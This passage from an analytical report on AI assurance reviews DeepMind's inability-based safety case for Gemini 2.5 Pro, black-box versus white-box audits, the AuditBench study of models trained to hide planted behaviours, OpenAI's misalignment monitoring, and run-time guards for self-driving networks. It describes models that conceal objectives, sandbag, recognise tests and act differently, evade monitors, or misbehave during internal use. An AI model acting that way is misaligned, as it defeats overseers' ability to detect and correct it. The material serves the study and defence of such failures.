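For the first premise, DeepMind compared the model to an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage it. For the second premise, DeepMind ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth evaluations covered skills such as hiding actions from a monitor and influencing somebody's decision. Most of the situational awareness evaluations tested whether the model would notice and change something in its own setup that was blocking its task. DeepMind judged that the model did worse than people on the stealth tasks and failed the situational awareness tasks.

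The argument requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities. If an assessor put the chance that the model had each ability at 20 per cent, and the two were independent, the chance that it had both would be only 4 per cent. However, a model that performed below its ability in one set of tests would probably do so in the other too, so the chance that it had both could be much closer to 20 per cent.

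DeepMind acknowledged many weaknesses in its own case. A model might act faster than its overseers, write code too complex for them to understand, or receive less oversight than an employee because oversight costs money. The evaluations might be too hard or too specific to predict behaviour elsewhere, and the human results used for comparison were few and noisy. Sandbagging or poor elicitation might also have lowered the model's scores. DeepMind expected the case to hold only for the model's immediate successors, within about four months.

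### The outside review

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had the chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers praised the case for its clear claim, which avoids the harder problem of proving that a model's aims are good. They also called the evaluations thoughtful, commended DeepMind for releasing them openly, and found the case unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters.

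They then rated how strongly the test results supported each claim:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
| --- | --- |
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that DeepMind tested | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in deployment | Weak |

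Only two of the five stealth evaluations gave meaningful support. A model could fail one of the others because it was bad at planning, so failure was weak evidence about its stealth. In another, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. Nine of the eleven situational awareness evaluations shared a single pattern, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Most of the eleven took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over time through a model's stored memory.

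The evaluations also covered a smaller system than the claim did. Barrett and colleagues modelled a realistic deployment as eleven components, including the language model, its tools and memory, its permissions, the monitors, and the people in charge. DeepMind had tested only the language model. The other components could supply what it lacked, for example if its instructions explained where it was running. DeepMind specified the setting only as "internal deployment", which could mean the laboratory or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

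The reviewers used two accidents to challenge the comparison with employees. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 an erroneous software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither required stealth. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were rare accidents among many harmless software changes, so they don't show that a model could get a damaging change approved whenever it tried. But the CrowdStrike case weakens the premise that causing severe harm under ordinary oversight requires exceptional stealth.

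Barrett and colleagues conclude that behavioural evaluations of a black box cannot on their own support such a critical deployment decision. One reason is that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate failure probabilities near $10^{-9}$. Another, specific to claims of inability, is that the tests record only actions, so they cannot show whether a model lacks situational awareness or has it and does not act on it. Examining the model's internal states might have helped to tell the two apart, but DeepMind did not do this.

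The reviewers judged the case by a demanding standard. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias, and they assumed that the case supported a decision to deploy the model, though they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or intended it as research. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to create, and their argument about black-box testing also relies on his earlier work, so it does not independently support his position. Their narrower finding, that the tests only weakly support the claims about deployment, depends less on that work and seems harder to dispute.

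The review also does not show that feature inspection would fill the gap. Much of what the reviewers found missing was a system description, a hazard analysis, evidence that the oversight works, and assurance of the company's processes. An assessor could obtain all of these by reviewing the design and testing the people and monitors involved.

### Black-box access and its critics

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, had already argued that outside auditors need more than a model's outputs. They distinguish four kinds of access:

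| Access | What the auditor can do |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box | Submit inputs and analyse the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as certain activations |
| White-box | See all weights and activations, and train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Examine code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results |

Outside-the-box access lets auditors carry out what is in effect a design review, and they can have it with or without access to the model's internals. According to Casper and colleagues, the publicly known external audits of the leading private models at that time had involved black-box access and limited background information.

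They point out that auditors with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Such auditors also cannot study a system's components separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. This would matter if somebody stole the model and ran it without the filter.

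Some advantages of white-box access do not depend on understanding features. Auditors can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Fine-tuning helps test claims of inability because, if a model still fails at a dangerous task after auditors have trained it on similar tasks, poor elicitation is a much less likely explanation. This evidence is still behavioural, although auditors need the weights to produce it.

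Casper and colleagues illustrate feature inspection with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In their example, an auditor worries that a model will answer conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare sample answers. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

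The logic is sound, but the favourable result is unlikely. A language model needs to track what the user has written, so a probe will probably find the user's politics in the activations of both sycophantic and impartial models. As with the zebra stripes, the auditor would then need an intervention.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly on the grounds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over documents, which may describe a system inaccurately. However, the guarantee does not hold for a model that recognises the audit and behaves differently.

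Developers worry that white-box audits could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or in secure rooms on the developer's premises. They compare these arrangements to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites, and to the confidentiality rules for financial auditors.

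### Looking for planted flaws

Planted flaws can also test whether deeper access helps auditors. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams detected the objective. Auditors can therefore find a concealed objective, but one model and four teams are too few to rank the tools. In a different exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, but they disagreed among themselves about whether sparse autoencoders would have helped.

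Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale. They chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, invented citations, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained four versions of a Llama language model to show each one, making 56 models in total. For each behaviour, they trained two versions on documents describing it and two on example conversations displaying it. They also trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stricter one, which penalised confessions, for the rest.

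The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tool, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
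| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are behavioural. They take the model out of its usual role, because a model that has learned to withhold something in its answers may still produce it when continuing a document or writing the user's turns. Another language model, the helper, writes many varied prompts. An auditor can use these tools without access to the model's activations, but needs more control over the input than a normal chat window provides.

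Five tools used the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders and an "activation oracle", a model that describes activations in words. Their average effect, compared with ordinary chat, depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Milder | +0.9 points |
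| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Internal tools helped a lot in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about proposed laws on AI. In the version trained on documents with the milder method, the investigator found it in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, because they revealed features related to regulation, which gave the investigator a topic to ask about. The activation oracle raised it to 14, and two of the behavioural tools raised it to 15. No internal tool helped to find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write the user's messages did help, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic.

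These results count against the idea that internal access is always better, but they don't cleanly compare the two kinds of evidence. The helper alone raised success rates by at least 16 points, so much of the difference comes from the engineering around each tool. Three of the internal tools analysed activations from only 50 general-purpose prompts. A behaviour that appears only with Anthropic's researchers may not show up in those activations, just as an inspector would not find a stripes feature in images without zebra crossings. The investigator also missed good leads. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. Sheshadri and colleagues think this gap between what a tool reveals and how the investigator uses it may narrow as agents improve.

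However, planted behaviours may be easier to find with internal tools than those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a network. If so, the internal tools had an advantage here that they would lack in a real audit.

Anyone using an audit in a safety case would need to know what it means when the audit finds nothing. AuditBench cannot show this, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator always submits ten guesses, so false alarms cannot be measured. Suppose there were no false alarms, which is a generous assumption, and an assessor gave a model a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden behaviour. If the audit would find such a behaviour 58 per cent of the time, a clean result would reduce that chance to 4.5 per cent. For the hardest models, which were trained on conversations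 with the stricter method, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, so a clean result would reduce the chance only to 8 per cent.

### How developers used internal evidence in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

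OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection instead of relying on a single claim about what a model cannot do. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them while its staff use them, and adds safeguards against misuse when it releases them. If a model is more capable than the tests suggested, another layer may still prevent harm.

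OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the use of internal evidence to monitor the company's own use of its models. Activation probes are the first layer of the monitoring system. An AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation form the later layers, and people handle the response. Probes used this way support the claim that staff would notice misbehaviour in time, not that the model is incapable of it. The claim about detection requires a measured detection rate for the behaviours that matter, but not a complete account of the model's features, which is probably out of reach for now. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current internal methods are sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

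According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards work on known kinds of failure, but weak evidence about how they would handle unfamiliar ones.

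Models may recognise when they are being tested, and this remains a concern. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses this and whether evaluation results carry over to real use. The company also simulates deployment, monitors models during training, and has auditors try to provoke misbehaviour. Changing a model's activations may be another approach. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues (2025), who studied whether this could make a model that recognises evaluations act as it would in deployment.

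Developers also publish test results for each major model in a system card. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, objects to general claims about alignment that rest on tests of everyday tasks. It asks OpenAI to write "better on the evals" if that is what the company means. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for similarly narrow claims about Gemini's performance on DeepMind's own tasks.

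## Whether reliable behaviour is enough without understanding, and what run-time guards add

Many safety engineers argue that nobody can test a driving network enough to know that it reliably avoids collisions. If testing could show this, it might seem unnecessary to find out what the network has learned, since people accept taxi drivers and medicines on roughly that basis. Some of these engineers would rather surround the network with simpler systems than try to understand it. A run-time guard is a separate component that checks or overrides the network while the car operates.

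### Licensed drivers and unexplained drugs

Licensing authorities give learner drivers an eyesight check, a theory test and a drive of perhaps 40 minutes, but don't examine their brains. Those who pass may then drive alone for decades. Asking drivers for their reasons is a poor substitute for inspection, because people often make up reasons afterwards. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* calls the human brain a "black box" on these grounds. Requiring inspection of a network's learned features therefore seems to hold it to a standard that no human driver has met.

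The driving test supplies very little of our confidence in a new driver. By the $3/n$ rule, 15 miles without a death give an upper limit of one death every five miles. The examiner can pass the candidate because people share a known make-up. Almost anyone who can see a pedestrian on a zebra crossing can also see one on bare asphalt, and people fail in familiar ways, such as drinking, speeding or falling asleep, which traffic law already addresses. We have no such strong prior for a new kind of network. Every car in a fleet may also run the same network and share its faults, whereas one person's bad habit affects one car. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* adds that one can at least question a person about a decision.

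The analogy with medicine comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that opaque decisions are already routine in medicine. As *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. London's stronger point, summarised in *The Deception of Certainty*, is that rigorous trials are a better guide than theories about mechanism, because some treatments with a convincing causal theory behind them turned out not to work. By this reasoning, an assessor of an automated vehicle should trust a large, well-designed test over a plausible explanation of its learned features.

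One reply is that trial results do not transfer for machine-learning models as they do for drugs. A drug trial recruits the kind of patient who will take the drug, and human bodies differ little from one town to the next. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes critics who make this argument, saying that a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. The zebra-crossing detector would have the same problem when it moved from main streets to side streets.

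The required failure rates differ too. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a fatal reaction, the upper limit on the risk is about 1 in 1,000, which may be good enough for a drug that treats a serious illness. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles, or one in every 10 million ten-mile trips, so a trial of 3,000 trips would be far too small for an automated car.

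London also limits his argument by contrasting medicine with fields such as structural engineering, where causal knowledge is much more complete. A car's brakes are like structural engineering in this respect, and nobody would approve them on trial results alone. Its trained detector is more like lithium, which doctors prescribe without fully understanding how it works. London's argument shows that not knowing a mechanism need not rule out a well-tested system, but it does not show that anyone can test a driving network well enough.

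### Misleading explanations and interpretable models

Another argument for behavioural testing is that an unreliable explanation can be worse than none. An assessor who sees a heat map over a pedestrian's body may stop worrying about stripes, although such maps can look right without reflecting the network's decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that explanations produced after the event only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. This defence works better for a doctor, who can weigh an explanation against other signs in the patient, than for an assessor who has to decide once for a whole fleet.

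In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes from the same weakness that developers should instead build models whose actual calculation a person can follow. An explanation that agrees with a black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and the number of previous offences, and predicts rearrest about as well as a commercial black box used in American courts.

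That example uses a table of meaningful facts, whereas a detector starts from pixels. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples and add up the similarities. If the zebra-crossing detector worked this way, an assessor might notice that the stored examples used in its night detections included the road surface. The assessor would still have to judge which aspect of an example produced the match, since two patches of road can resemble each other in brightness, texture or shape.

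If an interpretable detector missed more pedestrians than an opaque one, choosing it would lead to more deaths. Some writers on medicine call a preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice" for this kind of reason. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reject that charge and defend interpretable systems even where black boxes are more accurate. For a car, the better choice depends partly on whether the measured accuracy holds on the streets where the car will drive. A detector that scores 99.5 per cent by relying on stripes might do worse there than one that scores 99 per cent by recognising bodies.

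### Dependability and trustworthiness

In the June 2025 edition of their report on AI assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer not to trust the learned component at all, an approach they call the dependability perspective. Testing alone cannot show the very low failure rates that critical systems need, and nobody understands a trained network as completely as engineers understand a conventional design. In their view, engineers should therefore treat the network as a component that will sometimes fail, and surround it with parts they can understand and verify.

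They contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, whose supporters seek assurance of the learned component itself through careful training, analysis, testing and restrictions on its behaviour. Feature inspection and robustness proofs belong to this perspective. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between the two positions, according to how much a safety case relies on the quality of the learned part. They see merit in both, but in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a position paper from October 2025, they urge developers to stop pursuing "safe AI" and to work on the safe use of AI, treating learned parts as "untrusted black boxes".

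The premise about understanding is the most open to dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that researchers have linked some learned concepts to groups of neurons, but consider this far short of what assurance needs. That seems right if the safety case needs a complete account of the network. But an inspector who finds that a detector relies on stripes has learned something useful without one, and partial evidence can change an assessor's prior confidence, which conservative Bayesian inference then combines with test results.

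Experts from industry, universities and public bodies also favoured guards at a seminar reported in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024). They thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible. They had seen formal verification succeed on decision-making and path-planning components, and concluded that formal methods could help most with monitors and "safety wrappers" around the learned parts. Verifiers have since handled some large image networks, but only for narrow properties such as tolerance of small pixel changes.

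### A simple backup controller

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar guard. A radar measures the distance to any object ahead and how quickly the car is closing on it. A short conventional program calculates whether the car can still stop comfortably and, if not, applies the brakes, overriding the driving network if necessary. The program needs no learned component, so engineers can verify it by ordinary methods. The Volvo in the Tempe crash had roughly this kind of guard, but Uber had switched it off.

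Engineers can give strong assurance for such a system only within narrow limits. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph, and call such a narrow set of conditions a micro-ODD. Many crashes fall outside it. The paper cites an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and American Automobile Association tests in which production systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

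The backup can also brake when it should not. Suppose the driving network correctly recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup detects only an obstruction, so it brakes hard, and the car behind may hit the vehicle. If engineers make the backup less sensitive to avoid this, it will also respond later to a pedestrian.

### A rule-based safety envelope

A more flexible guard lets the network drive freely within calculated limits. The best-known set of limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, use a distance rule in the style of RSS. For a car following another vehicle, the smallest safe gap is

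$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_o^2}{2a_o}+v\,\delta$$

Here $v$ and $v_o$ are the speeds of the car and of the vehicle ahead, $a$ and $a_o$ are their assumed braking rates, and $\delta$ is the delay before the brakes act. The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is that of the vehicle ahead, and the third is the distance the car covers during the delay. A cautious designer assumes that the car brakes gently and the vehicle ahead brakes hard. At 100 km/h behind a vehicle doing 80 km/h, with braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the gap has to be about 80 metres.

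The guard then turns distances into limits on the pedals. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues represent both pedals by a single command, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. If $d$ is the distance to a pedestrian minus a safety margin, the car can stop in time from speeds up to $\sqrt{2ad}$, where $a$ is its braking deceleration. The guard subtracts the speed at which the car is closing on the pedestrian from this maximum, and divides the result by a constant to get the upper limit on the command.

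The following example uses invented settings: a car at 50 km/h, a stationary pedestrian, a margin of 2 metres, a braking rate of 4 m/s² and a constant of 5 m/s.

| Pedestrian's reported distance | Highest speed that still allows a stop | Upper limit on the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 m | 63 km/h | 0.71 |
| 26 m | 50 km/h | 0 (no throttle) |
| 18 m | 41 km/h | −0.51 (about half braking) |
| No pedestrian reported | none | 1 (full throttle) |

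If the network commands light throttle, say 0.2, when the pedestrian is 40 metres away, the guard does not change the command. At 18 metres, it replaces 0.2 with −0.51, the nearest permitted value. Other rules cover red lights, speed limits, obstacles on the planned path, and steering at speed, and the guard applies the strictest limit. An engineer can trace every intervention to the rule that caused it, but cannot trace the network's own commands in this way.

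The last row of the table shows that the guard has the same weakness as the verified braking controller. If the pedestrian detector misses somebody, the guard allows full throttle.

### Two channels and their shared failures

Engineers can protect against missed objects by adding a second channel that senses the road differently. The guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues has two channels for obstacles on the car's path. The first takes classified objects, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and adds their speed from radar. The second treats any solid radar return on the planned path as an obstacle, whatever it is. In one simulated test, the driving network steered towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard intervened because the second channel detected something solid.

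The benefit of a second channel depends on how often both fail together. Suppose that each channel misses an obstacle once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the car has to react. If the failures are independent, both miss it once in $10{,}000^2$, or 100 million, demands. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as heavy spray or a loose mounting. With $p$ for the failure rate of one channel and $\beta$ for the shared proportion, the pair fails with probability

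$$P=\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2=0.05\times10^{-4}+\big(0.95\times10^{-4}\big)^2\approx5\times10^{-6}$$

That is about once in 200,000 demands, 500 times as often as the independent calculation gives. Almost all of this rate comes from the first term.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail about once in |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 million demands |
| 1% | 1 million |
| 5% | 200,000 |
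| 20% | 50,000 |

Making each channel ten times more reliable would make the pair 100 times more reliable if the channels failed independently, but only ten times more reliable if 5 per cent of failures had causes shared by both channels.

Channels can also fail together even when they share no faulty part, because some scenes are hard for both. Suppose that 1 per cent of scenes are hard, that each channel misses 1 per cent of obstacles in those scenes, and that neither ever fails in an easy scene. Each channel still fails once in 10,000 demands overall. Even if the two fail independently within the hard scenes, both miss the obstacle in one in 10,000 of those scenes, or once in a million demands overall. This is 100 times the rate given by multiplying the two channels' overall failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplicative argument "simplistic" for this reason. They also doubt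 that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as happened with the Cruise car in San Francisco.

They add that validating independence is infeasible in the same way as validating a very low failure rate. To show that the second channel misses no more than 1 in 10,000 of the obstacles that the first one misses, a tester must observe about 30,000 failures of the first channel with no joint failure. At one failure per 10,000 demands, this takes 300 million demands, the same number needed to test the pair directly for a failure rate of one in 100 million. More modest targets are feasible, since about 60 failures of the first channel with no joint failure would support the claim that the second channel shares less than 5 per cent of the first's failures.

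Feature inspection could help here, although Bloomfield and Rushby do not propose it for this purpose. Two camera detectors from different suppliers may both rely on the stripes of zebra crossings if both learned from night recordings of them. An inspector could discover this shared cause before a joint failure by running the same intervention on each detector. Finding no such reliance would rule out only that cause, so it could not by itself justify multiplying the two failure rates.

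### Guards that depend on learned perception

Some guards need no learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a defined airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can check its position and turn it back, so the guard works however badly the learned pilot behaves. They suggest changing the task, where possible, to allow this kind of guard. A shuttle bus with its own fenced track, for instance, would not need to recognise pedestrians and cars.

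A car on a city street has no such boundary. To apply an RSS rule, the guard needs the positions of other road users, and recognising them from camera images currently requires machine learning. Engineers can verify the rule, but not the list of objects it uses. The guard therefore has the same problem it was meant to avoid, and its makers need some of the evidence required under the trustworthiness perspective.

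NVIDIA says its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end driving model alongside a parallel "classical safety stack". Waymo's guard relies more on learning. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate, independent and "AI-based" validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. But in its 2025 account of the driving model, Waymo wrote that the same part of the model generates both the paths and signals for validating them. If the layer depends on those signals, an error in the model could produce a bad path and also keep the layer from rejecting it. Neither account reports how often the driving model and the layer fail on the same scene.

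Bloomfield and Rushby propose three layers, modelled on nuclear power stations. A station has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a simple shutdown system that engineers have verified thoroughly. For a car, the layers would be as follows:

| Layer | How it perceives the road | What the safety case claims for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
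| Primary driving system | Learned perception | It usually drives well |
| Safety system | Different learned perception, perhaps simpler | It makes emergency interventions rare |
| Emergency backup | Conventional sensing, such as radar | It prevents the collisions within its scope |

The middle layer might detect objects without classifying them and keep a generous safety zone around each one. It would treat the cardboard box as a possible hazard and change lanes early, so the backup would not have to brake. The middle layer needs only modest assurance because the main safety claim rests on the backup. If the primary system caused one emergency every 1,000 hours and the middle layer handled 90 per cent of them, the backup would intervene once every 10,000 hours, which passengers might tolerate.

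This is a sensible way to use a component that nobody can fully assure, but the safety case then depends mostly on the backup. It would still have to show that radar and braking protect against enough of the ways a car can hurt somebody. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several backups, each suited to a micro-ODD, with a selector that chooses among them. In dense traffic, for example, the car could use radar and emergency braking, while on a highway it could use longer-range cameras and a program that reduces speed. The selector may itself need machine learning, although recognising a highway is much easier than recognising every pedestrian.

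Bloomfield and Rushby's longer-term proposal is to change how the car perceives. Most systems work from the image to a list of objects. In predictive processing, the car uses its current model of the surroundings to predict what the sensors should report next, then adjusts the model to reduce the error. A large error triggers a slower, more deliberate process. If a tracked vehicle suddenly vanishes, that process might infer that it is hidden by something undetected, such as a white truck against pale clouds, and slow the car. This would help if the pedestrian detector found someone on a zebra crossing and lost them as they stepped onto bare asphalt. It would help less with a person who had never entered the model, unless the system also detected that the raw image did not match its prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in this design and still want a conventional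 backup.

### Measured effects of guards on driving

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested their guard on TFv6, a driving network that combines cameras, lidar and radar. They left the network's weights unchanged and ran it in the CARLA simulator on 100 short routes with familiar hazards and 100 matching routes with unfamiliar objects and layouts.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
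| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Overall driving score, unfamiliar | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Overall driving score, familiar | 90.2 | 86.7 |

With the guard, pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of routes, and collisions with other vehicles from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent. However, the car drove too slowly on 92 per cent of routes, up from 72 per cent, and more runs ended because it took too long. The guard can only slow the car or limit its steering, so it cannot provide a better path. For example, when the network drove into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car there.

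The improvement on unfamiliar routes is large enough to take seriously, but the collision figures are based on few collisions. With three runs of each route, 6.3 and 3.0 per cent correspond to 19 and 9 pedestrian collisions in 300 runs, a difference that chance could just about explain. The unguarded scores also came from a public leaderboard, not from runs made alongside the guarded ones. The guard took its detected objects, map of the scene and planned path from the network it was guarding, and only the radar readings gave it partly independent information.

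Two other guards had smaller effects. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) reports that safeguards on another driving model reduced the scenes with an incident from 103 to 90 out of 3,625. At-fault collisions fell only from 11 to 10, and the average driving score dropped from 0.936 to 0.924. *GuardAD* (2026) adds logical rules to a language model that drives in simulation, and reports that completed routes rose from 8.46 to 12.32 per cent, a relative gain of 46 per cent. The guarded car still failed about seven routes in eight, so a guard of this kind reduces harm from a weak driving model but does not make it safe.

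### Monitors that read activations

A monitor can also check the perception network and raise an alarm when the network has probably missed something. Some monitors detect unfamiliar activations, much as surprise adequacy does. Others are trained on examples of past mistakes. Neither kind requires anyone to know what the activations represent, so an engineer can use a network's internals at run time without inspecting its learned features.

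Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a detector that finds road users with lidar. Their monitor records five statistics of the activations in each channel of selected layers, such as the average and the maximum. It uses these statistics from the last four frames, which cover 1.5 seconds, to estimate whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. The test set had 6,019 frames, of which 918 contained a miss.

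| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Good frames it flags by mistake |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 95 per cent setting, the monitor would raise about 4,700 alarms on the test set. Only 18 per cent of them would be correct, which is little better than flagging frames at random, since 15 per cent of all frames contain a miss. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only about 4 per cent of the frames without one contain a miss. But only a fifth of all frames pass without an alarm, and a car that slowed down for the rest would hardly be usable. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism. It did better than the detector's own confidence scores, which were worse than guessing, probably because busy scenes contain both more missed objects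 and more objects detected with high confidence.

A second vision model can provide a partly independent check. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the internal activations of a person detector with the output of DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabelled images. A monitor learns to convert both into short vectors that point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone in the image. If the directions differ too much, the monitor rejects the image.

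The detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in all the ordinary test images, and 84.5 per cent of those in the images that the monitor accepted, with the threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. It therefore still missed about one person in six in the accepted images. With three methods that only check for unfamiliar input, the detector found about 65 per cent, hardly more than with no monitor. A detector can miss people in familiar scenes and may work well in unfamiliar ones. In rain, snow and fog, it found 71.4 per cent with the monitor, against 67 to 68 per cent with the same three methods. With the monitor, the average over six unusual kinds of image was only 34.2 per cent, but most of these were cartoons, sketches and similar images, which matter little for driving.

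Such a monitor might not protect the people whom the zebra-crossing detector misses. If the company trained the monitor on the same night recordings as the detector, it would have few examples of people on bare asphalt, and might accept those scenes for the same reason that the detector fails in them. Zimmermann and colleagues make this less likely by using a separately trained vision model, but they train the comparison itself on labelled examples of the detector's successes and failures. The company would still have to include night scenes away from crossings in those examples, or test the monitor on such scenes.

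## Assurance methods and technical standards for learned components

By now the company with the zebra-crossing detector could have test results, robustness proofs, an inspector's findings and a run-time monitor. Engineers use assurance methods to turn such evidence into an argument, and technical standards set out what the argument has to cover. Most of these methods and standards deal much more with tests, data and process than with what a network has learned.

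### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building a safety case for a single machine-learning component. The method has six stages, and engineers fill in a template argument at the end of each. They work through the stages alongside development and return to earlier ones when later results require it. The method mainly suits networks that learn from labelled examples before release, such as pedestrian detectors.

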